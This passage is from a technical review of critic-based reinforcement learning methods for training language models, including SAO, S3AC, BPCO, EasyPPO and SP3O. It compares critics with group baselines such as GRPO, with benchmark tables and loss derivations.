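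With one response per prompt, the simplest baseline is the average reward of the batch, but this ignores how hard each prompt is. Shen and colleagues show the difference using long failed responses, which all earned a reward of −1, so a batch average would have treated them alike. With a critic, the average advantage of these responses was close to zero on hard prompts, where failure was expected, and below −1 on easy ones.

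### SAO and GLM-5.2

Hou and colleagues call their method Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO). Z.ai used it in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. The method can therefore run at that scale, but the published comparisons all use a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks.

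SAO makes three changes to how the critic learns. It updates the critic twice for each policy update, so the critic keeps up with the changing policy. It freezes the critic's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different tokens, because Hou and colleagues traced unusually large critic gradients to them. It also pretrains the critic on much more data. Hou and colleagues call the extra data essential but don't compare different amounts.

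For agents, SAO also changes GAE. An agent's text alternates between its own actions and tool output, which it didn't write. SAO skips the tool output and compares the value at the end of one action with the value at the start of the next. When a search returns something useful, the rise in value then counts towards the action that ran the search. Hou and colleagues also tried one value per turn, but after 400 steps this scored 87.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8% for token-level values.

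In the main mathematics experiments, the model could run Python code. The table shows the results of changing one part of the method. BeyondAIME is a harder set of contest problems.

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| No frozen attention layers | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of the prompt's last 8 rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

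The critic was clearly much better than a running average of past rewards. The evidence for the other two choices is less consistent. Freezing attention mattered a lot on AIME but hardly at all on BeyondAIME, while the second critic update mattered more on BeyondAIME.

Much of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from dropping tokens from the policy update if their probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. Ordinary GRPO reached 84.2% on AIME 2025 before collapsing after about 160 steps. With this rule, GRPO trained stably and reached 93.5%. Replacing GRPO's groups of responses with single responses and a critic then added 3.8 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the same replacement raised the score from 27.0% to 29.8%.

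Hou and colleagues also simulated learning from users whose tastes change. A judge rewarded one writing style for a while, then switched to another. Rewards recovered quickly after each switch with a critic, but more slowly when the baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference.

### SAO without the pretrained critic

Z.ai's pretrained critic isn't public. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAO works without it. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps. The critic started as a copy of the policy and trained for only ten steps before the policy began to change. The table shows the difference from GRPO in percentage points, averaged over three years of AIME problems.

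| | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text only | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Reasoning with a Python interpreter | −6.0 | +1.4 |

Without pretraining, SAO at first fell well behind GRPO on both tasks. It ended slightly behind on plain reasoning and slightly ahead on the agent task. The early deficits are much stronger evidence than these final differences, each of which amounts to between one and two problems, since three years of AIME contain only 90.

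Bai and colleagues blame the untrained critic. When the policy started to change, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on plain reasoning and −5 on the agent task, and it reached zero only at about steps 30 and 36, respectively. The timing fits this explanation on the agent task, where the policy was behind from the start and caught up as the critic improved. It fits less well on plain reasoning, where training accuracy began to fall behind only after about 50 steps, when explained variance was already positive. The critic may still have been too inaccurate to match a group average.

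Their remedy, Li²SAO, starts with groups of responses and later switches to single responses. In the first phase, the policy trains on GRPO's advantages, and the critic learns to predict how far each response's reward will differ from the group's average. Because the average is subtracted, the critic can't reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are hard. Training switches to single responses once the critic predicts these differences well enough and can rank finished responses to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues report that this matches or beats GRPO early on and improves later results. Training has to wait for groups again, but only in the first phase.

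### A value head that dominates the gradient

Shen and colleagues found two faults in the way critics are usually pretrained. The first concerns the value head. In their critic for a 35-billion-parameter model, the value head has only 2,048 weights but accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. This doesn't contradict SAO's finding that attention was a source of large gradients, because the attention layers in Shen and colleagues' critic were already frozen.

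The usual random starting weights also make the first predictions erratic. If the internal state has $H = 2{,}048$ components of about size 1, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 give predictions with a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{2048}\approx0.45$. S3AC draws the weights with a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$ instead, which reduces the standard deviation of the predictions to about 0.02.

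With rewards of −1 and 1, a critic that always predicts 0 has a loss of 0.5. Over the first 20 updates, the average loss was 0.72 with the larger starting weights, worse than always predicting 0, and 0.45 with the smaller ones. By the end of pretraining, the losses were 0.24 and 0.21, so most of the benefit of the smaller weights was temporary.

As the second part of the remedy, S3AC raises the limit for gradient clipping from the common value of 1 to 10. Clipping scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds the limit. Early gradients in pretraining had an average norm of about 14, so a limit of 1 would shrink a gradient of that size fourteenfold, including the small part that trains the rest of the network. In a comparison with two or three seeds per setting, the higher limit cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 with either limit and without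 clipping.

The optimizer may explain why clipping mattered so little. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, and similar optimizers divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If clipping shrinks nearly every gradient by a similar factor, the steps barely change. For the same reason, a large head gradient doesn't necessarily leave the rest of the network with small updates. The gradient imbalance is real, but the experiments show little sign that it held the critic back.

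### Few long responses that succeed

The other fault is in the pretraining data. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses can learn to expect long responses to nearly always fail, and that expectation becomes badly wrong as the policy improves. With rewards of −1 for incorrect responses and 1 for correct ones, the average reward of these long responses rises from −0.9 to about 0.24.

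S3AC therefore pretrains the critic on responses from policies of different strengths, whereas the original form of value pretraining used one frozen policy. Because the pooled policies have different chances of success, the critic partly learns an average over them, unless it can infer a policy's strength from the text of its responses. The stronger policies came from earlier experiments, so a team training a model for the first time wouldn't have their responses.

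The pooled critic had higher explained variance early in policy training, and the policy learned faster. After 1,600 steps, the policy averaged 80.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9% when the critic was pretrained only on the initial policy's responses. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of data quantity, because the pooled data contained five times as many responses and almost ten times as many tokens. Early in training, the policy is still close to the initial one, so the critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses should have had an advantage. It did worse, which suggests that the amount of data explains at least part of the difference.

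### How much S3AC gained

Once policy training begins, S3AC combines choices from earlier recipes. The critic learns from the observed reward, with five times the policy's learning rate and two passes over each batch. The policy uses VAPO's length rule with $\alpha=1.5$. The table compares S3AC with the best critic-free method tested in each setting. For groups of responses, this was GRPO-X, which is GRPO with several later improvements. For single responses, it was REINFORCE++ or FlashREINFORCE, which both use the batch's average reward as the baseline. Scores are averages over different benchmarks for different models, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

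| | Responses per prompt | Best critic-free method | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 1 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5 billion | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5 billion | 1 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 1 | 70.4 | 80.9 |
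| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

S3AC won six of the seven comparisons. Its largest gain was with single responses at 35 billion parameters. In that setting, both critic-free methods improved at first and then declined, while S3AC kept most of its gains for 1,600 steps.

Part of the advantage at 35 billion parameters came from choosing better prompts. S3AC estimates the policy's success rate on each prompt from the critic's prediction and the results of past attempts, then favours prompts near 50%. It always accepts a prompt estimated at 50%, but accepts one estimated at 0% or 100% only 30% of the time. When Shen and colleagues turned this selection off, the score with groups fell from 80.5 to 79.0, which was still 2.6 points above GRPO-X, which didn't have the selection. The run at 397 billion didn't use it either, so its 2.2-point lead is a better measure of the critic's contribution.

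With 4,096 responses per batch, the group run scored 80.5 and the single-response run scored 76.9, so groups were 3.6 points better even with a critic. Single responses scored 80.9 with 8,192 responses per batch. However, the group run generated more responses than it used, because it discarded groups in which every response earned the same reward.

S3AC takes 27% to 40% more time per policy update than GRPO-X, and the paper compares the methods after similar numbers of updates, not after equal time. Shen and colleagues also didn't systematically test how much the results vary between seeds. The gains at 35 and 397 billion parameters are unlikely to come from a lucky run, since they appear on every benchmark at both sizes, but the differences of less than a point at 1.5 billion could easily be chance.

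### Testing one change at a time

Qi and colleagues isolated individual faults with their small test, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems it could already solve. A sound method should raise the reward to nearly 100%, so a failure points to the optimization rather than the difficulty of the problems. They then changed one part of PPO at a time and arrived at Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO).

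The first fault Qi and colleagues found was in the policy update. With $\lambda=1$, ordinary PPO improved and then collapsed. PPO limits the *ratio* of new to old probability. With $\epsilon=0.2$, it stops rewarding increases in a rare token's probability once it has risen from 0.001 to 0.0012, but lets a common token's rise from 0.8 to 0.96. Training became stable when they limited the change in probability itself, so PPO can collapse for reasons other than the critic.

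Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99, which lets the critic's errors bias the advantages, made training unstable again. The researchers kept this setting as a stress test and looked for changes to the critic that would make training stable under it.

One problem was that the critic could predict impossible values. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward must lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary value head can output any number. BPCO passes the head's output $z$ through a function that keeps it in range:

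$$V_\phi(s)=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(z)$$

This restored stable training at $\lambda=0.99$. It may help because the bias from bootstrapping in GAE is a weighted average of the critic's later errors, and an error can't exceed 1 when predictions and true values both lie between 0 and 1.

Next, Qi and colleagues trained the critic on the observed reward instead of a bootstrapped target, which made learning faster and steadier. With the bootstrapped target, explained variance had quickly approached 1 even though training remained unstable. The target consisted mostly of the critic's own earlier predictions, so it was easy to match. Explained variance is useful only if it compares predictions with actual rewards.

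The last fault was in the scaling of advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from each advantage and divide by the batch standard deviation. If the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic correctly predicts 0.99, a correct response gets an advantage of 0.01 and a wrong one gets −0.99. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, so dividing by it makes every advantage about ten times larger, even though the policy has little left to learn and should change slowly. Without this scaling, the model fitted the training problems about as well and did better on AIME 2025.

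In a larger test, on 40,300 problems with responses of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO also beat both a group method with 16 responses per prompt and an otherwise identical critic-based method without the bounded values and unscaled advantages. It beat both again with Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the base version of that model, it beat the other critic-based method and about matched the group method. When the researchers removed each change separately in a large run, they found that bounding the values still helped clearly, while leaving the advantages unscaled made only a modest difference.

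### Noisy prompts and unfinished responses

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to train the critic on responses that reach the length limit before they finish. Developers often leave these responses out of the policy update because the model might have been about to answer correctly. If they also leave them out of the critic's training, the critic learns to predict the expected reward for responses that finish within the limit instead of for all responses.

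Suppose the policy finishes half its responses to a prompt, 60% of the finished ones are correct, and unfinished ones earn 0. The expected reward is 0.3, but a critic trained only on finished responses would learn 0.6. Finished responses would then have an average advantage of zero, which would not encourage the policy to finish. If the critic has learned 0.3, their average advantage is +0.3, which encourages finishing. In a run that excluded unfinished responses from both the policy and critic updates, the share of unfinished responses rose towards 100%, while the average reward of the few finished ones kept improving. EasyPPO therefore excludes unfinished responses from the policy update but still trains the critic on them.

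Zhou and colleagues found another fault in how much each prompt influences the critic. If the value head receives an internal state $h$, its expected squared gradient is

$$\|h\|^2\Big[\big(V_\phi(s)-\mathbb E[R\mid s]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)\Big]$$

The first term is the critic's error, which shrinks as the critic learns, while the second is the randomness of the reward, which remains. Prompts with highly variable rewards therefore eventually dominate the gradient, even when the critic has nothing more to learn about them. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It sets a minimum for the divisor so that a group with identical rewards doesn't get unlimited weight. With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of 16, a group with identical rewards gets four times the weight of one in which half the responses are correct.

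This weighting resembles the cross-entropy loss in *Start Classifying*, which also makes errors count more when the outcome is nearly certain. For small errors on 0-or-1 rewards, two-class cross-entropy divides the squared error by the variance. EasyPPO divides it by the standard deviation, so its weighting falls between those of cross-entropy and ordinary squared error.

EasyPPO also splits each of the critic's batches into four smaller ones, so that clipping an extreme gradient affects fewer other responses. Without the weighting, these smaller batches led to a lasting collapse because each one averages out less noise.

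The researchers trained 9-billion-parameter models on three kinds of task. These included FrontierCS, a set of open-ended programming problems with graded scores, and Search-R1, which trains a model to answer questions with a search engine. The table gives the best validation scores.

| | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, unfinished responses removed from the policy update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
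| HL-Gauss (classification) | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO, without its loss on correct answers | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO's gains in best score are modest, but the evidence for its stability is stronger. It was the only method that didn't collapse on any task. On FrontierCS, Zhou and colleagues repeated the two best methods with three different starting critics. EasyPPO never collapsed, while the second-best method collapsed in two of three runs.

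EasyPPO needs 16 or 32 responses per prompt to estimate how variable the rewards are, so it still has to wait for each group of responses to finish. The comparison also omits GRPO, which could use the same groups without a critic. The results are good evidence for this way of training a critic, but they don't show that the critic is worth having.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues addressed that question directly in November 2026 with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They argue that the answer depends mainly on how many responses go into each policy update. A critic reduces noise but can add bias, and larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias.

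To make this precise, they measure how closely a method's gradient points in the direction of the true one. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, and let $\nu$ be the method's noise relative to the size of its average gradient. With $B$ responses per update, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With 100 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.22. With 10,000 responses, the figures are 0.78 and 0.91. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,200 responses. A $\lambda$ closer to 1 brings PPO's $c$ closer to 1, so GRPO needs more responses to overtake it.

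In simulated control tasks, where the researchers could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts, the formula predicted the measured cosines well. They didn't repeat this check for language-model training, but the scores followed the pattern the formula suggests. The mathematics runs used Qwen2.5-3B with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and the terminal agents used Qwen3.5-4B with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The table gives average test scores for GRPO and for PPO with $\alpha=0.5$.

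| | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

PPO led with small batches, but its lead disappeared as batches grew. The lead lasted longer for terminal agents, where PPO was still 4.6 points ahead at 512 responses. The two settings differ in much more than length, so we can't conclude from them alone that longer tasks favour a critic. The control tasks allow a cleaner comparison. On a pendulum-balancing task, with PPO relying heavily on its critic ($\alpha=0.1$), GRPO took the lead at 4 attempts per update when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and only at 65,536 when they had 200.

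PPO can use much less computation than GRPO. For terminal agents, PPO with 128 responses per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared, but PPO would have used less than half as much as GRPO even with all of it included. With 2,048 responses per update, the critic no longer improved the result, and GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computation. Each terminal setting had only one training run, so the exact point at which the two methods are equal is uncertain.

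Wei and colleagues used privileged critics, which could have made PPO look better than usual. But in mathematics, policies trained with privileged and ordinary critics scored within a point of each other at every batch size tested, although the privileged critic predicted the outcome far better late in the response. Its explained variance at the last token was 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary critic.

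These results help explain why other teams reached different conclusions about critics. SAO's experiments used 128 responses per update on long agent tasks, where one would expect a critic to help. S3AC's runs with groups used 512 responses per update at 35 billion parameters and 1,024 at 397 billion. PPO had little or no lead at those batch sizes in Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs. However, S3AC's responses could reach 50,000 tokens or more, and longer tasks seem to need larger batches before GRPO matches PPO.

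### Warm-up, λ and learning rates

The recipes still disagree about how to prepare the critic, how much the policy should rely on it and how fast it should learn.

| | Critic's preparation | Policy λ | Critic's learning rate relative to the policy's | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | large pretraining set, then 10 steps | α = 1.5 | 5 times | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues | two passes over pooled responses | α = 1.5 | 5 times | 1, 8 or 16 |
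| Qi and colleagues | none in the small test, 15 iterations in larger runs | α = 0.4 | 10 times (small test) | 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 steps | λ = 1 | 2 times | 16 or 32 |
| *T1* | warm-up | – | 30 times | 1 |
| Wei and colleagues | 200 or 250 updates | α = 0.1 to 1.5 | 2.5 or 5 times | 1 |

Qi and colleagues' finding that warm-up made no difference is the exception, probably because of their setting. Their problems were easy, and they trained for 1,500 iterations with a critic that learned ten times as fast as the policy, so it had plenty of time to recover from a bad start. They still warmed up the critic in their larger runs. Bai and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to what happens when the policy starts changing too soon on harder problems.

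It is much less clear how much preparation a critic needs. Wei and colleagues pretrained their critic on 3,200 responses for mathematics and 16,000 for terminal agents. Zhou and colleagues used about 15,000 responses to AIME problems over their 30 steps, whereas Shen and colleagues used 1.85 million responses for their largest model. Larger models and longer responses may need more data, but none of these papers varies the amount while keeping everything else fixed.

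The learning rates differ by a factor of 15, although they aren't directly comparable because some recipes also update the critic more often. *T1* uses by far the highest relative rate, with a warmed-up critic. Its reward counts how many of a task's checks the agent passed, so the critic has to predict a wider range of outcomes than success or failure, which may make a fast-learning critic more useful. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. But an earlier attempt with a pass-or-fail reward had never beaten its starting point, so the richer reward may explain much of the gain. *T1* also warns that a well-calibrated critic doesn't guarantee a better policy.

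The recipes in the table differ less in their use of $\lambda$ than they appear to. Every recipe that specifies the critic's targets trains the critic on observed rewards, and nobody recommends a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 or 0.99 for the policy. The recipes still differ in how much of the final reward reaches the first tokens of a response directly, and the best choice probably depends on batch size. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, $\alpha=0.1$ beat GRPO with 16 responses per update. With 1,024 responses, $\alpha=0.1$ scored 2 points below GRPO, and $\alpha=1.5$ scored within half a point of it.

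## Critics that stay flat within a response (September 2026)

By autumn 2026, researchers could train critics stably on large models and get good baselines from them, but few had checked whether a critic's value changes at the right places within a response. Li and colleagues checked ordinary PPO critics and found that their predictions hardly moved when the true chance of success rose or fell sharply partway through a response. They called this value flattening, and reduced it by training the critic at only three or four positions per response, which also produced a better policy. Their measurements are more convincing than their explanation of why the remedy works.

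### Critic values at 20 points in a response

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response and $\lambda=1$ for both the policy and the critic. They then measured the value at 20 points in each of 64 responses, spaced 5% of the response's length apart. The last point was the finished response, whose value is its reward. At each of the other 19, they estimated the value by sampling continuations from the same policy, as *VinePPO* had done. They started with 128 continuations per point and added 64 at a time, up to 256, until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than about 0.04 either side of the estimate.

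When the true value is 0.5, even an estimate from 256 continuations has a margin of error of 0.06. The difference between two of these estimates has a standard error of 0.044, so a jump of 0.2 or more between neighbouring points is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

The sampled values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. This happened at several stages of training, in both correct and incorrect responses. Li and colleagues plotted examples chosen for their large jumps, but a wider comparison of neighbouring points gave the same result, with most of the critic's changes close to zero. *TPPO* later found that a PPO critic predicted the direction of such changes no better than chance.

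The sampled reference values may be too high late in long responses, because each continuation could run to 8,192 tokens however long the partial response already was. In training, a response that reaches 7,000 tokens has fewer than 1,200 left. This error should grow gradually along a response, so it is unlikely to create sudden jumps.

As training went on, the critic became better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones, while its predictions varied less within each response. Separation was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher average prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This measure pools responses to different prompts, so a critic can score well just by predicting how hard each prompt is. In the earlier example of prompts solved 90% or 10% of the time, a critic that predicts only the prompt's success rate scores 0.9, compared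 with 0.5 for random guessing. The PPO critic may have been turning into a prompt-level baseline.

A critic that can't distinguish the important steps from others will look flat, whether or not training pushes it towards flatness. For example, one step might lead to success 90% of the time and another 10%. If the critic can't distinguish them, its best prediction after either step is the average, 0.5.

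### Larger mazes

Li and colleagues trained critics on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, to see whether flattening also occurs outside language. The state is the player's square, and its value is the chance of reaching the goal from there, so they could compare the critic's estimates with the true values across the maze. As they enlarged the maze and kept the training settings fixed, the estimates became smoother across the squares and less accurate.

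Flattening therefore also happens outside text. But with fixed training settings, a critic gets less training per square in a larger maze. An 8×8 maze has four times as many squares as a 4×4 one, and the route to the goal is longer. The experiment can't separate the effect of more states from the effect of too little training on each.

Too little training can smooth out a value function. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, studied a toy problem whose state is a single number but whose values rise and fall many times. After 400 passes over the data, a four-layer network missed much of this detail, even when they trained it directly on the true values. A network three times as deep did no better, but the original network fitted well after 2,000 passes.

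The reason is that such networks learn broad trends quickly and sharp changes slowly. An update at one input also moves the predictions at similar inputs, so it is hard to raise one prediction while lowering its neighbour. Yang and colleagues used small networks trained from scratch, so their finding may apply less to a critic built from a language model, which has already learned that one word can change the meaning of a sentence. Their finding does fit the FrozenLake result well.

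### The variance term in the critic's loss

Li and colleagues instead look for the cause of flattening in the critic's loss. At $\lambda=1$, every state in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ its average over the response. Each error $v_t-R$ is the sum of $v_t-\bar v$ and $\bar v-R$. When we square this sum and average over the response, the cross terms cancel, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves

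$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response. Li and colleagues call it an implicit variance penalty and argue that it favours flat predictions.

On a single response, a flat critic can have a lower loss than a correct one. In the four-token example, the correct critic predicted 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the answer was wrong. Its loss is 0.158, of which 0.106 is the squared error of its average prediction and 0.052 is the variance of its predictions. A critic that predicted the average, 0.325, at every token would have a loss of 0.106.

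Flat predictions lose their benefit over many responses, because average squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the state's true value, however much the true values vary along a response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that equal targets don't imply equal values.

Suppose half the responses to a prompt use a good method and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half use a bad one and succeed 10% of the time. For simplicity, each response has only two states, one before the choice of method and one after it. The table gives the average loss of a flat critic and of a correct one.

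| | Error of the average prediction | Variance within the response | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.5 throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Predicts the true values | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The correct critic adds 0.04 to the variance term but lowers the other term by 0.12. The variance term can therefore contribute to flattening only if data is limited, the network is not flexible enough or training is incomplete.

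### Too few outcomes for too many states

A critic trained on limited data can memorize outcomes. If it can identify a training response from the opening words, it can predict that response's final reward at every later token, which gives zero loss and a perfectly flat profile.

DeepMind ran into this problem with AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a value network to predict the winner from every position in a collection of human games. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share one outcome, much as successive states in a response differ by one token. The network memorized the games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against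 itself, and the error became 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

Training a PPO critic on a few positions per response differs from AlphaGo's remedy because it drops most of the states and adds no outcomes, while AlphaGo's network was trained on 30 million separate outcomes. PPO also generates new responses in every round, so the critic has little opportunity to memorize any one of them, although it can still memorize how hard each prompt is.

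Training at every position has helped in some other settings. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) compared two kinds of model for judging solutions to grade-school math problems. One predicted after every token whether the solution would be correct, and the other judged only the complete solution. The token-level model learned more slowly but ended up more accurate, while the other soon began to overfit.

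Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, where they trained models to identify a text's topic or sentiment from its first few tokens. In seven of eight comparisons, a single classifier trained on beginnings of every length beat classifiers trained only on the length being tested.

They also showed why many outcomes may be necessary. In a simple chain with $W$ possible states at each step, learning an early state's value from final outcomes alone gives about $W$ times the squared error of learning it from the estimates at later states (bootstrapping). Bootstrapping can pool sequences that start differently but later pass through the same state. On real text, its predictions also changed less from token to token and were usually more accurate, so smooth predictions are not always a fault. However, long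 chains of thought rarely share states, and bootstrapped targets have worked badly for PPO critics on them.

One example also suggests that a critic trained at every token can avoid flattening. Shen and colleagues trained the critic for their 35-billion-parameter model this way, on final rewards from a large pool of responses. In one response they plot, the critic's estimate rises when the policy finds the candidate values and again when it works out the requested term. They don't compare these estimates with sampled continuations, so the example can't show how often such changes are accurate.

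### Nearly identical gradients from neighbouring tokens

The second cause that Li and colleagues propose is that neighbouring states produce nearly the same update. Two states one token apart share almost all their text, so the critic's internal states $h_t$ are also similar. The value head's gradient at each token is proportional to the prediction error times $h_t$. All tokens in a response share the same $R$, which is 0 or 1, so all the errors have the same sign as long as the predictions lie between 0 and 1. Similar internal states then give gradients that point in nearly the same direction. The measured gradients were very similar throughout training, and the similarity decreased with the distance between tokens. The critic's internal states also varied little within a response. Although a response can have thousands of states, their variation had an effective rank of only 4.33 in the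 median response, meaning it was spread over roughly four independent directions.

This helps explain why a critic has trouble learning a sudden change. The critic needs different gradients for the states just before and after a mistake to lower its prediction for the second without also lowering it for the first.

It doesn't explain why training at every token should make the problem worse. The loss is an average, so if ten neighbouring tokens have the same gradient, using all ten gives the same update as using one and only adds computation. Leaving the other nine out of the loss doesn't keep their predictions from changing either, because an update at one token also changes the predictions at its neighbours.

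### Training the critic at three or four positions

The remedy, sparse proximal policy optimization (SP³O), applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth position at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The targets and the policy's objective stay the same, and the critic still supplies a value at every token. SP³O differs from the similarly named SPPO, which uses a single value for the whole response.

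Li and colleagues compared the critics with sampled continuations after subtracting each response's average, so that only differences within a response counted. SP³O reduced the squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, which corresponds to reductions of 20%, 6% and 11% in root-mean-square error. As training progressed, SP³O's critic also got better at separating correct from incorrect responses without becoming flatter, and the median effective rank of its internal states rose to 5.63.

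SP³O trains its critic at exactly these three test points, so the averages don't show how accurate it is between them. In six plotted examples, the critic follows the sampled values more closely over the whole response, but six is a small sample. Li and colleagues also tested each critic on its own policy's responses, so the two sets of responses differed, and one may have been easier to judge.

The policies improved at both model sizes. The table gives average scores in percent over seven mathematics benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

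| | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 17.95 | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 23.58 | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, general reasoning | 19.26 | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general reasoning | 38.21 | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

SP³O beat PPO in mathematics by 8 points with the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model but by only 2 with the larger one. The smaller model's PPO run may have gone unusually badly. It solved 70% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 78% for GRPO, whereas PPO was slightly ahead of GRPO with the larger model. The 2-point gain is probably a better guide to what SP³O adds when PPO trains normally.

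A slightly less flat critic also seems unlikely to raise the score by 8 points. At $\lambda=1$, more accurate values help only by reducing noise. Suppose the randomness of the outcome contributes 0.10 to the variance of the advantages and the critic's errors contribute 0.05. Cutting the critic's squared error by a quarter would lower the total variance from 0.150 to 0.138, which helps about as much as generating 9% more responses.

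Li and colleagues accept that baseline errors don't shift the average gradient, but argue that they still matter in a finite batch and can affect which tokens PPO clips when it updates the policy several times on the same data. They made only two policy updates per batch, so the effect of clipping was probably small. SP³O's policy also produced longer responses than PPO's and changed more smoothly during training, but these differences could as easily be effects of better learning as causes of it.

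### Fewer positions or fixed positions

With the smaller model, Li and colleagues varied the number of positions at which they trained the critic. Average training reward was highest with three positions, stayed high with four and eight, and fell nearly to the level of ordinary PPO with 16 or 64. This seems to support the idea that training at too many positions flattens the critic.

The variance term can't explain the pattern, though, because it applies to any set of two or more positions and barely depends on how many there are. Suppose a critic correctly predicts 0.2 for the first half of a response and 0.8 for the second half. The table gives the variance term for this critic, along with the mathematics scores from the actual experiments.

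| Where the loss applies | Variance term in the example | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Every token (PPO) | 0.09 | 37.60 |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 0.08 | 45.57 |
| Three random positions | 0.06 on average | 36.59 |

SP³O's main positions leave the penalty almost unchanged. Random positions weaken it the most, because they sometimes all fall in the same half of the response, yet they gave the lowest score. Eight and 64 evenly spaced positions would both have the full penalty of 0.09, but eight worked well and 64 did not. Only a single position per response, as in AlphaGo's second dataset, removes the penalty.

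Li and colleagues suggest that well-spaced positions do better because they avoid repeated updates from similar states, whereas random positions can fall close together. But with three random positions, the closest two are on average 12.5% of the response apart, the same distance as between neighbours when eight positions are evenly spaced. So crowding alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

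A simpler explanation for the poor score of random positions is that three random tokens are a random sample of the tokens PPO uses. Over many responses, they give roughly the same average gradient as PPO, with more noise. The main difference is that long responses no longer count for more than short ones. Random positions should therefore score close to PPO or a little lower, and their 36.59 against PPO's 37.60 fits this well. Using fewer positions evidently doesn't help by itself, so most of SP³O's gain must depend on keeping the positions fixed.

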